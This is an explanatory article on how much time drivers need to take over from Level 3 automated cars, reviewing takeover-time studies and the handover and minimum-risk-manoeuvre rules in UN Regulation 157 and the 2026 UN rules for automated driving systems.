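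The delegates also had to consider whether cars could keep driving for that long. They did not consider handovers such as the one at the end of a motorway critical, because the car would still be working perfectly, and were more concerned about sudden events and failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *Revised OICA-CLEPA input concerning automated steering transition demand* (2015) records that the chair expected manufacturers to be able to achieve four seconds by the time the rules took effect. The Netherlands called four seconds "already the minimum". A longer time is easier for the driver but harder for the manufacturer, whose system has to keep control after reaching its limits.

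Those four seconds were the time a watchful driver would have before having to steer. Regulation 157 instead requires the car to escalate its warning after four seconds at the latest. The drafters may have kept the number because a driver who has not reacted by then probably needs a stronger signal, but the 2015 records do not establish a connection.

The origin of the ten-second minimum is less clear. Gail and colleagues had warned that the values for handovers would need reworking for Level 3. In February 2018, the UN working party on brakes asked for a draft on Level 3 lane keeping within nine months, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ACSF* (2018). That June, the group received a Japanese proposal on transition demands, comments from manufacturers and suppliers, and two studies of takeovers. One study, from the South Korean testing institute KATRI, compared takeover times by demographics,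 behaviour and strength of warning, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions*.

None of the 188 titles in the lists of United Nations drafting papers for 2019 and 2020 mentions a ten-second limit. The lists also do not show which government or manufacturer proposed it, or what the others wanted instead. Most likely, the drafters wanted to allow much more time for a driver who might be reading than for one already watching the road. That would justify more than four seconds, but it does not explain why they chose ten rather than eight or twelve.

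They were also writing for cars limited to 60 km/h. The 2023 amendments raised that limit, but GlobalAutoRegs mentions no change to the ten-second minimum in its summary of them. A driver probably needs about as long to put down a book at either speed, but at 130 km/h the car travels more than twice as far in that time. The traffic the driver first saw on looking up may therefore have changed much more by the time they take the wheel.

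## Experiments on how long people need to take over

Most alert drivers can put down a tablet and switch the system off within ten seconds, but they often need longer to take in the traffic around them. Someone who has to wake up first needs much longer than ten seconds. Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators, and the results vary widely, partly because researchers have timed different things.

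Some experiments measure the time to the driver's first response, such as looking up or touching the wheel. Others measure how long the driver takes to switch the system off, usually by braking, steering or pressing a button. A few keep measuring until the driver's steering and awareness of traffic are back to normal, which may be well after the car has stopped driving itself. The ten-second minimum in Regulation 157 is best compared with the switch-off time, since the driver responds to a demand by deactivating the system.

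### From looking up to driving normally

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed several of these steps in a single experiment. Kuehn works for the German insurers' accident research body (UDV), the other two for the Technical University of Braunschweig. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 sat in a simulator without motion and travelled along a motorway at 120 km/h. One group drove manually, one watched the road while the car drove, one read newspaper articles on a tablet and one played Tetris on it. The researchers chose Tetris because it is hard to interrupt. After a highly distracting drive, the drivers took this long:

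| What the driver did | Time after the takeover request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road (90% of drivers) | 3–4 s |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals (90%) | 6–7 s |
| Switched the system off (90%) | 7–8 s |
| First checked a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Nine out of ten drivers switched the system off within ten seconds, but many of them had not yet looked in a mirror when they did. At 130 km/h, a driver who switches the system off after eight seconds and first checks a mirror after twelve travels 144 m in between.

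The manual drivers were warned at the same point and did not check immediately either, so automation did not cause all of that delay. The distracted drivers' glances came up to five seconds later than theirs. A glance is also only a rough sign of awareness, since somebody can look in a mirror without noticing the lorry in it. The 60 participants were split into four groups of about 15, so the slowest tenth of each group was only one or two people.

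Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied how people drive after the automation switches off. They analysed 37 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, on a simulated 70 mph motorway. In one drive the automation switched itself off every six minutes. In another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both, drivers made few steering corrections for about ten seconds, then a great many, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.2 km in that time. Drivers' gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds after the switch-offs triggered by looking away, but was fairly steady after the predictable six-minute ones.

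The study is sometimes cited for its finding that drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control, but they got no advance notice, so the finding does not show that ten seconds' notice is too short. Eriksson's University of Southampton thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, suggests that the lack of notice may have lengthened the lag. A car approved under Regulation 157 would have kept steering during the lag. The figure of 35 to 40 seconds is more relevant because it covers driving after the handback, though a driver who had ten seconds to prepare might settle sooner.

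### Why the average is under three seconds

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, mostly means, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

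Ten seconds may be less generous than these results suggest, because most of the experiments were about emergencies. In 295 of the 520 cases, the driver had at most eight seconds before a collision or was told to react as quickly as possible. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in these cases and 3.95 seconds where there was little urgency. Another 62 averages came from Level 2 systems, whose drivers have to watch the road anyway. The averages also exclude people who never reacted, since they had no takeover time to report.

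Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more warning. In an experiment by Payre and colleagues, which Eriksson's thesis reviews, drivers took 4.3 seconds on average after a two-second warning. With 30 seconds' warning, they averaged 8.7 seconds on one occasion and 6.8 on another. When Politis and colleagues gave drivers a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average. Drivers who are not in a hurry use the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat.

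It is hard to derive a legal minimum from takeover times, because a long time may reflect a careful handover and a short one may reflect panic. The Bundesregierung describes simulator studies in which tired drivers had either five or six seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those given five seconds began to act sooner, but they took over worse and braked too hard. If lawmakers raised the minimum to 15 seconds, average takeover times would probably rise too, but that would not mean handovers had become more dangerous.

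### What makes a takeover slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which is the best way to isolate the effect of one factor:

| Factor | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a hand-held device | +0.29 s |
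| Being able to expect the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and expectation each rest on five or fewer studies.

Watching a film on a fixed screen adds about a third of a second to takeover time, while holding a tablet or phone adds more than a second. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than noticing and processing the request. Regulation 157 stops films on the built-in display, which addresses only the smaller delay. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning hand-held tasks wherever takeovers may be urgent.

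Practice shortens the published average takeover times. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, and many were therefore no longer new to takeovers. A driver who gets a takeover demand in a new car after two weeks of uneventful commuting will probably respond more like a participant on the first attempt than on the fifth.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference in takeover time between younger and older drivers across six studies, one of which compared groups with average ages of 20 and 70. They suggest that older drivers compensate for slower reactions by taking over promptly even when there is no need, and by becoming less absorbed in other tasks. There is little evidence on drivers over 80.

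In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, other traffic lengthened takeovers. But when German researchers tested drivers on public motorways, in a car that only appeared to drive itself, average takeover times fell as traffic became denser, the Bundesregierung reports. The quicker takeovers were no better, and the steering tended to be less even. Both results can be true, because looking out for other cars takes time, but dense traffic also puts pressure on the driver to act.

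The same German project, which also included test-track drives, indicated that drivers need longer to take over in flowing traffic than in stop-and-go traffic. A ten-second minimum written for 60 km/h may therefore be too short at 130 km/h, where drivers are much more likely to be in flowing traffic.

### The slowest drivers

Two groups of drivers can have the same average takeover time even when the slowest drivers in one group take much longer than those in the other. Eriksson's thesis cites an experiment by Belderbos in which drivers who were not supervising the car had ten seconds' notice to take over. The average time was 5.86 seconds in one condition and 5.87 in another, but the standard deviations were 1.57 and 4.01 seconds. One standard deviation above the average is therefore 7.4 seconds in the first condition and 9.9 in the second, which leaves far more drivers in the second close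 to the ten-second limit or past it.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure, such as those before a planned motorway exit. According to Eriksson's thesis, 26 people aged 20 to 52 sat in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph until a voice asked them to resume control. They were told to do so only when they felt it was safe. They did this once with nothing else to do and once while reading *National Geographic*.

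| | Nothing else to do | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 3.17 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 6.06 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 20.99 s |

The slowest takeover of all was by a driver who was not reading, so the extremes are not simply people absorbed in a magazine.

The middle of the distribution is a poor guide to these extremes. Takeover times roughly follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail on the slow side. For the reading drivers, the median was 6.06 seconds and the middle half of the times spanned 2.39 seconds. A log-normal curve with those values has a standard deviation of about 0.29 on the logarithmic scale. On this curve, about 4% of takeovers take more than ten seconds, and one of 21 seconds or more should happen about once in 100,000 attempts, but in the experiment one happened within about 300.

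These drivers were also well practised, because they were asked to switch between manual and automated driving every 30 to 45 seconds, which left them no time to become absorbed in an article. But they had no reason to hurry, so a driver who took 20 seconds to take over might have been able to do it in ten.

The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) concludes that designers should consider the whole range of takeover times, not just the average. This is sound advice, but no minimum can accommodate everyone. A manufacturer that allowed 26 seconds, enough for the slowest person in this experiment, would still have to decide what the car does when a driver takes 30. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues say their analysis is unsuitable for setting a generally safe time because crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver.

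### Simulators and real roads

Almost all of these figures come from simulators, and only five of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. In a simulator, researchers can present the same broken-down vehicle to every participant and let a tired or distracted person crash without hurting anybody. This makes simulators useful for finding out which conditions slow people down, for example that a hand-held phone slows them down more than a fixed screen.

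Simulator experiments are less reliable for measuring how many seconds people need to take over. Knowing they cannot be hurt may make participants slower, while expecting something to happen may make them quicker, so no simple correction converts simulator times into road times. Kuehn and colleagues call their figures an approximation, but add that more recent studies show simulator times correlating well with times in real cars.

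Eriksson's thesis directly compares takeover times on the road and in the simulator. Twelve people drove a Tesla with Autopilot on the M40 and M42 motorways in England, while an experimenter in the back seat triggered the same spoken requests as in the simulator. Their median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, about a second and a half faster than in the simulator when drivers were not reading. The slowest driver took 15.41 seconds.

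Other differences between the trials could have contributed to that second and a half. In the simulator, drivers could switch off the automation only by pressing a button on a tablet in the centre console, while in the Tesla they could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also completed extra training and, because Autopilot is a Level 2 system, had to watch the road. The Tesla trial is therefore weak evidence of how long a driver reading a novel would need. But it does show that long takeovers also happen outside simulators, since a trained driver who was responsible for watching the road once took more than 15 seconds when nothing was urgent.

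Neither method shows how people behave after months of driving their own Level 3 car. They might respond faster with practice, or start ignoring takeover demands that have always turned out to be harmless. Mercedes and BMW have dropped Level 3 from their new models, so researchers have few new owners to study.

### Waking from sleep

Regulation 157 does not allow the driver to sleep, but the car may need up to 45 seconds to detect that the driver is asleep and issue a demand. The experiments suggest that a driver who is fully asleep will not be ready to drive ten seconds after the demand.

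Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, used brain-activity measurements to confirm that participants were asleep before asking them to take over. The drivers made errors in the takeover and then drove worse than usual. *Resync* (2021), a paper on waking passengers in automated cars, summarises two experiments by Wörle and colleagues. It reports that 60 seconds should be enough for a takeover after sleep, though reactions were about three seconds slower, and that driving was significantly worse when drivers had 15 seconds to take over.

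A newer experiment produced much longer times. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025), in *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, let nine people nap during 33 simulated drives at the Fraunhofer institute IOSB and measured the time from the alarm until the drivers switched the automation off. The average was a minute and a half, and the longest was about three and a half minutes. However, the drivers were under no time pressure, and the researchers had Level 4 cars in mind, which could wait. The result therefore does not contradict the 60 seconds, which came from an experiment on how quickly people can take over when they have to.

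Drivers who are tired but awake do better. UDV's *Tiredness and level 3 –automated driving* concludes that 12 to 15 seconds' warning is enough for most drivers after a long drive, so the insurers' researchers would allow even these drivers more than ten seconds. The study also recommends limiting Level 3 drives to 15 minutes when the driver has nothing else to do, because people tire quickly and technical systems cannot judge their condition with certainty.

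If the driver is asleep, stopping earlier may well be safer than driving on for a minute with nobody able to take over. A driver who wakes at the eighth second, stares ahead and grabs the wheel is more troubling, because the system may accept this as an attentive response and switch off while the driver's abilities are still impaired. Extending the ten seconds would not prevent this.

### What the German government drew from the research

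The German government's 2021 report, an evaluation required by the 2017 law, summarises much of the German research. In a simulator study by Damböck and colleagues, drivers given eight seconds' notice performed on average about as well as manual drivers. Some still made mistakes, and the researchers advised adding a safety margin. Petermann-Stock and colleagues, who studied motorway traffic jams, concluded that the system should keep driving for five to ten seconds after requesting a takeover. They recommended eight to ten seconds for a comfortable planned takeover and noted that drivers may still be building awareness of the traffic after taking over.

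Ten seconds is at the top of both ranges, which may be where the minimum came from. The German government states that the regulation's requirements for the takeover procedure rest mainly on input from the Federal Highway Research Institute, which would have known this work, but it does not link the ten seconds to any particular study. Zhang and colleagues cite two other reviews from the time. One, covering 17 studies, considered ten seconds adequate, and the other judged less than seven insufficient for a fully distracted driver.

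The report does not recommend a takeover time or a change to the ten-second rule. It says that it is not an evaluation in the literal sense, because no car with such a system had yet received approval. It proposes a scientific evaluation once the systems are on the market, with a way to identify the cars in accident statistics and access to their technical data. Postponing the evaluation was reasonable given the lack of cars, but it meant that the government had tested the 2017 rules only against evidence from simulators and trials.

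In a study relevant to how drivers could use the ten seconds better, Walch and colleagues added an explanation in pictures and text before the takeover request. Participants preferred having the explanation and took slightly longer to take over, but some still acted before looking at the traffic.

### The British insurers' objection

The strongest public opposition to ALKS in Britain came from the insurance industry. In October 2020, the Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, the insurers' vehicle research centre, objected to a government proposal to treat these systems as automated and allow their use at up to 70 mph. They argued that the systems were assistance systems because they could not do everything a competent driver does, such as changing lanes to avoid debris, and still relied on a person to take back control. When the government announced in April 2021 that cars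 with ALKS could qualify as self-driving, Thatcham repeated the objection and warned that the description would confuse drivers about what their cars could do.

This was partly a dispute about terminology, since relying on a person to take over does not by itself make a system Level 2. The more serious concern was safety if the driver is too slow to take over.

According to the Bundesregierung's account of the regulation, the system keeps driving and avoiding collisions during the takeover demand, then stops the car if nobody takes over. If a driver needs 20 seconds, the system therefore still controls the car. This answers the concern that safety depends on a person reacting within ten seconds, provided that the system can detect the dangers it has to handle.

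The reply is less convincing on what happens next. Under the version of the regulation the insurers criticised, the car could not change lanes, so a driver who was slow to respond could end up stationary in live motorway traffic. The reply also doesn't help with the driver who responds quickly but badly. The system no longer has to keep driving once an attentive driver has switched it off, and the experiments show that drivers often do this before checking a mirror. Those drivers would benefit more from help with the surrounding traffic than from a longer countdown.

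## The minimum risk manoeuvre when nobody takes over

If the driver does not take over, the car has to stop itself. Paragraph 5.5 of Regulation 157, in the text that the United Nations consolidated in March 2023, sets out how. The minimum risk manoeuvre follows an unanswered transition demand or a severe failure, and ends only when the car is at a standstill or the driver switches the system off. The system cannot cancel the manoeuvre just because the road has cleared, and the same rule applies to the transition demand.

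### From the first braking to the standstill

Suppose the commuter has slept through the demand at the roadworks. The car starts to slow and switches on its hazard lights. The signals inside must now become more urgent, for example by displaying a flashing red steering wheel with moving hands, along with a sound, a vibration or both.

The system must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², which brings a car from 130 km/h to a standstill in nine seconds. It may brake harder for a very short time, for instance to jolt the driver awake, or after a severe failure. Paragraph 5.5 sets no minimum deceleration. A car slowing from 130 km/h at 0.5 m/s² would travel 1.3 km over 72 seconds, which could be sensible if the next hard shoulder is a kilometre away, although a car moving slowly in a fast lane is also a hazard.

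During the manoeuvre, the driver can still take over in the same ways as during the demand. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The hazard lights stay on until somebody turns them off, and the car must not move away without manual input. Paragraph 5.5 does not require any check on the driver at this point. The attentiveness test applies while the system is active, so a driver who has just woken up could pull out from a standstill into fast traffic without passing it.

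After "any" minimum risk manoeuvre, even one the driver interrupted after a second, the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start. A commuter who responds 11 seconds after the demand may therefore have to drive the rest of the way, or stop and restart the car. The block prevents someone who slept through one demand from going straight back to sleep, and it gives other drivers a reason to respond in time.

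The 2023 wording may leave a loophole. Another paragraph treats an automatic restart by a stop-start system as a new engine start, so on a literal reading the block could end in the next traffic jam. Supplement 4 changes this terminology, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### From stopping in lane to reaching the hard shoulder

The original United Nations regulation, in its January 2021 version, was written for traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and a car approved under it had to stay in its lane. The car was not allowed to cross a lane marking even to swerve around an obstacle.

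In September 2020, before the regulation had entered into force, Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h and, separately, allowing lane changes. Most of the delegations named in the minutes of the UN working party on automated vehicles, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, were "rather supportive", including France, China and the United Kingdom. Switzerland opposed the higher speed because it was already reviewing its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support either proposal. The United Kingdom was meanwhile drafting rules for lane changes during the minimum risk manoeuvre.

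Working out the details took almost two more years. The United Nations list of drafting papers for 2021 includes a study by the Japanese laboratory NTSEL of such lane changes, several Japanese position papers, and a proposal from car makers and suppliers on the hazard lights. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the expert group was still reporting in May 2022 on which systems operating above 60 km/h would need to be able to change lanes.

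Under the final text, a manufacturer may specify a maximum speed above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. A system limited to 60 km/h, like BMW's, may still stop in its own lane, while one that works at 95 km/h, like Mercedes's, must be able to change lanes.

The car must stop wherever the risk is lowest "under the given circumstances", which include the traffic, the weather and any failures in the system, so it may not reach the hard shoulder. Possible stopping places include an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop across the lane marking. A car that cannot change lanes stops in its own lane. If it cannot detect the lane markings, it follows a path that suits the traffic and the road.

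### Changing lanes with traffic behind

During the manoeuvre, the car may change lanes only if this reduces the risk to its occupants and other road users. Its sensors must cover the front, sides and rear, it must have no failure that would make the lane change unsafe, and there must be a gap that is already open or about to open. The car must also slow down first where appropriate, for example to match the speed of the next lane.

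The car normally has to wait three seconds after the minimum risk manoeuvre starts before changing lanes. The delay presumably gives the driver a last chance to take over and lets other drivers notice the hazard lights. The car may change lanes earlier if the hard shoulder is about to end, if a failure makes it necessary, or if the lane change would be no more critical than an ordinary one. While changing lanes, the car must use its indicator instead of the hazard lights, which come back on afterwards.

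A car in the fast lane that brakes at 4 m/s², the hardest normal braking, would stop before it reached the shoulder. If it keeps its sideways acceleration to 1 m/s², the limit it must aim for while crossing a marking, it needs at least 3.7 seconds to move across 3.5 m, about the width of a lane. On a motorway with three lanes in each direction, it needs three such moves to reach the shoulder. These take about 11 seconds, and the initial wait brings the total to 14. Braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h would stop the car after nine seconds, whereas braking at 2 m/s² would give it 18, enough time to reach the shoulder.

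The regulation also limits how much the car may disturb the traffic behind it, but it is more lenient here than for an ordinary lane change, such as overtaking a lorry:

| | Ordinary lane change | During the minimum risk manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Braking it may cause an approaching vehicle | 3.0 m/s² | 3.7 m/s², as an aim |
| Gap it must keep from that vehicle | Distance the automated car travels in 1 s | The same, or the distance in 0.5 s if moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder |
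| Gap from a vehicle behind that is no faster | Distance the following vehicle travels in 1 s | Distance the following vehicle travels in 0.7 s |

The first two rows apply unless traffic rules are more specific. They also depend on when the other driver is assumed to start braking. The regulation sets this at 0.4 seconds after the car begins to cross the marking if the car was already moving sideways and had the other vehicle in full view for a second beforehand, and at 1.4 seconds otherwise.

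Suppose the commuter's car has slowed to 80 km/h and wants to move into a slower lane, where another car is approaching at 130 km/h, a speed difference of 13.9 m/s. Using the 0.4-second figure, an ordinary lane change would need a gap of about 60 m. The approaching car would close 6 m of that gap before its driver brakes and another 32 m while slowing to 80 km/h, leaving 22 m between the cars. During the minimum risk manoeuvre, a gap of 43 m is enough.

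If the car has been indicating for at least three seconds before crossing the lane marking, the rule for the manoeuvre can even assume that the other driver brakes without delay. This is optimistic, because that driver may expect the car to wait or may be looking at a phone. The shorter gaps are still defensible if the car would otherwise stop in the fast lane, where the drivers behind would have to brake much harder.

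If the car's sensors detect no approaching vehicle, it must also assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling at the speed limit plus 30 km/h or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. For a hard shoulder, the assumed speed is 80 km/h, or the car's own speed plus 40 km/h. On a German motorway without a speed limit, a car may approach at over 200 km/h. Supplement 4 restricts lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles, but GlobalAutoRegs describes this as a limit on regular lane changes. Leaving out lane changes made during the manoeuvre matters less, because the car is then usually moving away from the fastest lane.

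A car moving into a regular lane must not brake at more than 2 m/s². If it leaves too little space for the vehicle behind, it also must not brake harder for two seconds after the lane change. Neither limit applies during the manoeuvre if the car has to brake harder to reach its stopping place.

### Stopping before a planned exit

Before a planned event such as the commuter's exit, the transition demand has to leave enough road for ten seconds of driving plus the braking distance:

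distance = 10*v* + *v*² / 2*a*

Here *v* is the speed in metres per second and *a* is the deceleration. The 524 m needed at 130 km/h falls to 201 m at 60 km/h:

| Speed | Ten seconds of driving | Total, braking at 4 m/s² | Total, braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 201 m | 236 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 351 m | 438 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 524 m | 687 m |

These figures assume the car keeps its speed during the demand. It needs less distance if it slows down earlier. For a car in the fast lane at 130 km/h, the last column is more realistic, because braking at 4 m/s² would not leave enough time to reach the shoulder.

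The rule requires the car to stop before the exit, but it does not require a safe place to stop. Suppose the hard shoulder ends 800 m before the exit because of a bridge. A demand issued 687 m before the exit would satisfy the rule, but the shoulder would already have ended, and the best place left to stop might be the slow lane. A manufacturer with good map data could avoid this by issuing the demand a few hundred metres earlier. The general duty to keep the car free of unreasonable risk supports doing so, although the rule itself, in paragraph 5.4.2.1, does not mention it.

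### How emergency braking differs

The system performs an emergency manoeuvre when the car is about to hit something, whether or not the driver has responded to a takeover demand. If the car in front brakes sharply while the commuter is reading, the system may brake with full force and then drive on without issuing a demand.

| | Minimum risk manoeuvre | Emergency manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | No response to a demand, or a severe failure | A collision that braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent |
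| Braking | Normally up to 4 m/s² | As hard as the car can, if necessary |
| Leaving the lane | To reach a safer stopping place | To avoid the collision, then back again if possible |
| End | Standstill, or the driver switches the system off | The danger has passed, or the driver switches the system off |
| System afterwards | Off until the next engine start | Still driving |

Since 2023, a suitably equipped car may also cross a lane marking to avoid a collision. Crossing must be at least as safe as braking in lane, must not cause another collision, and must not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake "unmanageably". The regulation sets no deceleration figure for "unmanageably", unlike the rule for the minimum risk manoeuvre, which uses 3.7 m/s². The car should also slow down early for dangers within its sensors' range, rather than rely on swerving once they become urgent.

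Both manoeuvres can happen in the same few seconds. If another car cuts in while the commuter's car is slowing down for the roadworks, the system may have to brake at 8 m/s² to avoid it. Once the danger has passed, the minimum risk manoeuvre must continue until the car is at a standstill or the driver takes over.

### What remains of the human fallback

SAE's description of Level 3 requires less of the car than Regulation 157 does. *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a glossary entry from the European automated driving project FAME, quotes the 2021 edition of J3016, in which Level 3 assumes that a person is available to take over whenever necessary. In the table of roles in *Level of Driving Automation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, that person decides whether and how to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stopped state. The system "disengages an appropriate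 time after issuing a request to intervene". A Level 3 car could therefore meet SAE's description and still leave nobody driving if the person fell asleep. Regulation 157 rules that out by requiring the system to keep control until the car has stopped.

Under the regulation, the car normally stops under control whether or not the commuter responds, which weakens the claim that the human is the fallback. Severe failures are the main exception, because an alert driver could then make a real difference. Otherwise, the commuter's response determines whether the journey continues, and often whether the car ends up somewhere better than its own lane.

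The automatic stop also makes it harder to distinguish Level 3 from Level 4. An article published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that if a minimal risk condition is any stop a system can manage, then every system that reliably stops itself is Level 4, and Level 3 no longer exists. The article suggests distinguishing the stop a system can achieve from the stop one should expect of it. The expected stop is outside the traffic lanes, unless the road or the rest of the car makes this impossible.

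In two of the article's examples, a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and a blizzard blocks a narrow road. No automated system could reach the shoulder in either case, so stopping in lane is the most anyone could expect. In the third, a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Here the automated system itself has failed, though stopping in lane may still be the best it can do. A Level 4 manufacturer promises that the system will reliably achieve the expected stop, while a Level 3 manufacturer leaves that to the driver.

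By this test, cars approved under Regulation 157 remain Level 3. The regulation counts the system's own failures among the circumstances that can justify stopping in lane, and it lets a 60 km/h system stop there just because it cannot change lanes. The faster systems come closer to Level 4. The article acknowledges that it can be hard to tell which parts of the car, such as a brake actuator, belong to the automated system. That would make the test harder to apply to some failures, but not to a car designed without the ability to leave its lane.

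Engineers do not always use the same name for a stop in lane either, even though the danger to the driver behind is the same. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) treats it as a minimal risk condition if the automated system brings it about, but as a "failure mitigation strategy" if that system has lost its backup power or its computing capability.

### Stopped in a live lane

The danger depends largely on whether approaching drivers can see the stationary car in time. Suppose two cars are travelling towards it at 130 km/h, two seconds apart. The first driver swerves around it two seconds before reaching it, and the second driver sees it only then, 144 m ahead. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, 90 m are left for braking. Braking at 5 m/s², the second car hits the stationary one at about 72 km/h. At 8 m/s², it stops 9 m short. Hazard lights help little here because the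 first car hides them.

A low speed limit for the system does not remove this risk. If a 60 km/h system stops in the middle lane of a traffic jam, the cars behind are moving slowly and their drivers probably expect to brake. But the jam may clear ten minutes later while the driver is still unconscious, leaving the car stationary among vehicles travelling at 130 km/h. Paragraph 5.5 does not require the car to call for help, and the car may not move to the shoulder by itself once the manoeuvre is over.

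Whether stopping improves safety depends on why the driver has not responded. If the driver has had a heart attack, stopping is clearly better than continuing with nobody in control. If the driver needs 20 seconds to put away a laptop and look around, a longer wait could make the stop unnecessary, but waiting is hard to justify when the system has lost its view of the road.

The insurers who criticised the original rules in 2020 and 2021 were right to worry about this, and the lane-change requirement only partly addresses their objection. It does not help with systems limited to 60 km/h, and it is least useful when heavy traffic or a failed sensor keeps a faster car in its lane.

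Researchers could use the cars' own records to count these stops, but not to tell how many were in live lanes. The data storage system must log every minimum risk manoeuvre with its date and time, but the regulation's minimum list of data does not include the car's position. Nor does the system have to store a completed lane change unless a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or a similar event follows within 30 seconds. A car that reached the hard shoulder and one that stopped in the middle lane could therefore leave the same record. To compare the risks of the two kinds of stop, researchers would also need location data or police reports.

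## Fixed limits or a safety case: the UN rules of 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The rules that WP.29 adopted on 24 June 2026 cover automated driving systems (ADS) in general, in towns as well as on motorways, so limits written for a car in a motorway lane would not always fit. The new rules instead rely on the manufacturer to show that its system is safe, and they appear to set no minimum time for a handover.

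WP.29 adopted two texts with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, like Regulation 157, and leads to type approvals that other countries recognise. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to the 1998 agreement, under which each country writes the requirements into its own law. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the global regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars, such as the United States.

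Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft. It would take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months.

### Features with and without a fallback user

The rules distinguish two kinds of automated feature. An ADSF-1 (roughly Level 3) needs a fallback user to resume control when prompted, and an ADSF-2 (roughly Level 4) does not. The global regulation defines a driver as a human who performs at least part of the dynamic driving task, according to Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*. A fallback user reading a novel while the system drives is therefore not the driver for technical purposes, though national traffic law may still treat them as one.

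*Fallback user* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines the role as someone who can take over within a time "appropriate for the defined non-driving related activities". Under that definition, a person allowed to play a game on a tablet might get more time than one allowed only to look out of the window, but Regulation 157 sets the same ten-second minimum for both.

A car with an ADSF-2, which needs no human help to drive, may still have a steering wheel that a passenger wants to use. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) warned this autumn that the text could be misread as requiring the system to start handing over whenever a user asks. They want the system to start a handover only if it finds the user available to drive. Without that check, it could give control to someone unfit to drive, such as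 a passenger who has just woken from a nap.

### How the car asks for a takeover

The drafting papers use the term "deactivation procedure" for the handover. A deactivation procedure started by the system corresponds to a transition demand. As in Regulation 157, the system must confirm that the fallback user is available. Before it gives up control, it must also confirm that the user is "suitably engaged", which includes touching the steering wheel and looking at "the driving task relevant area".

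The last phrase originally began with "a" instead of "the". ETSC, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Canada secured the change in spring 2026, along with guidance that divides the area into zones for the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. According to GlobalAutoRegs, looking at one zone may be enough under this guidance in some situations but not in others. This could correct a weakness in Regulation 157, under which a driver who looks only straight ahead passes the test. An assessor could now expect a mirror check before a handover in dense traffic. But the manufacturer and the assessor still have to work out when one zone is enough.

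A takeover request may also have a cause unrelated to the system's abilities. Under the April wording of British guidance, an ADSF-1 may respond to a police officer's signal to pull over by handing control to the fallback user.

GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the new rules and the proposed changes mention no minimum number of seconds. They refer to the "time available for transition", which depends on the situation. The ten-second minimum therefore almost certainly has no counterpart in Regulation 185. A minimum would also be hard to apply because, according to the same four countries and ETSC, the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. They propose that an advance notice, such as a message that the exit is two minutes away, should not count as the start.

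Their other proposals would bring back much of Regulation 157's detail, though not its numbers:

| Regulation 157 | Proposed for the 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| Light plus a sound or vibration | The same combination until the handover ends |
| Stronger warning within four seconds | Stronger warning if the user does not re-engage within an "expected time" |
| Film on the built-in display stops | Activities that the car allows only because it is driving itself stop |
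| Attentive driver with a hand on the wheel | User in a position to operate the controls, looking at several relevant areas and responding appropriately |
| Automatic stop no earlier than ten seconds after the demand | Automatic stop once the time available has run out |

These governments had supported the new approach, or at least not blocked it, and within four months they were asking for more detailed rules on the handover. They evidently do not trust every manufacturer to design a good warning from its own safety analysis.

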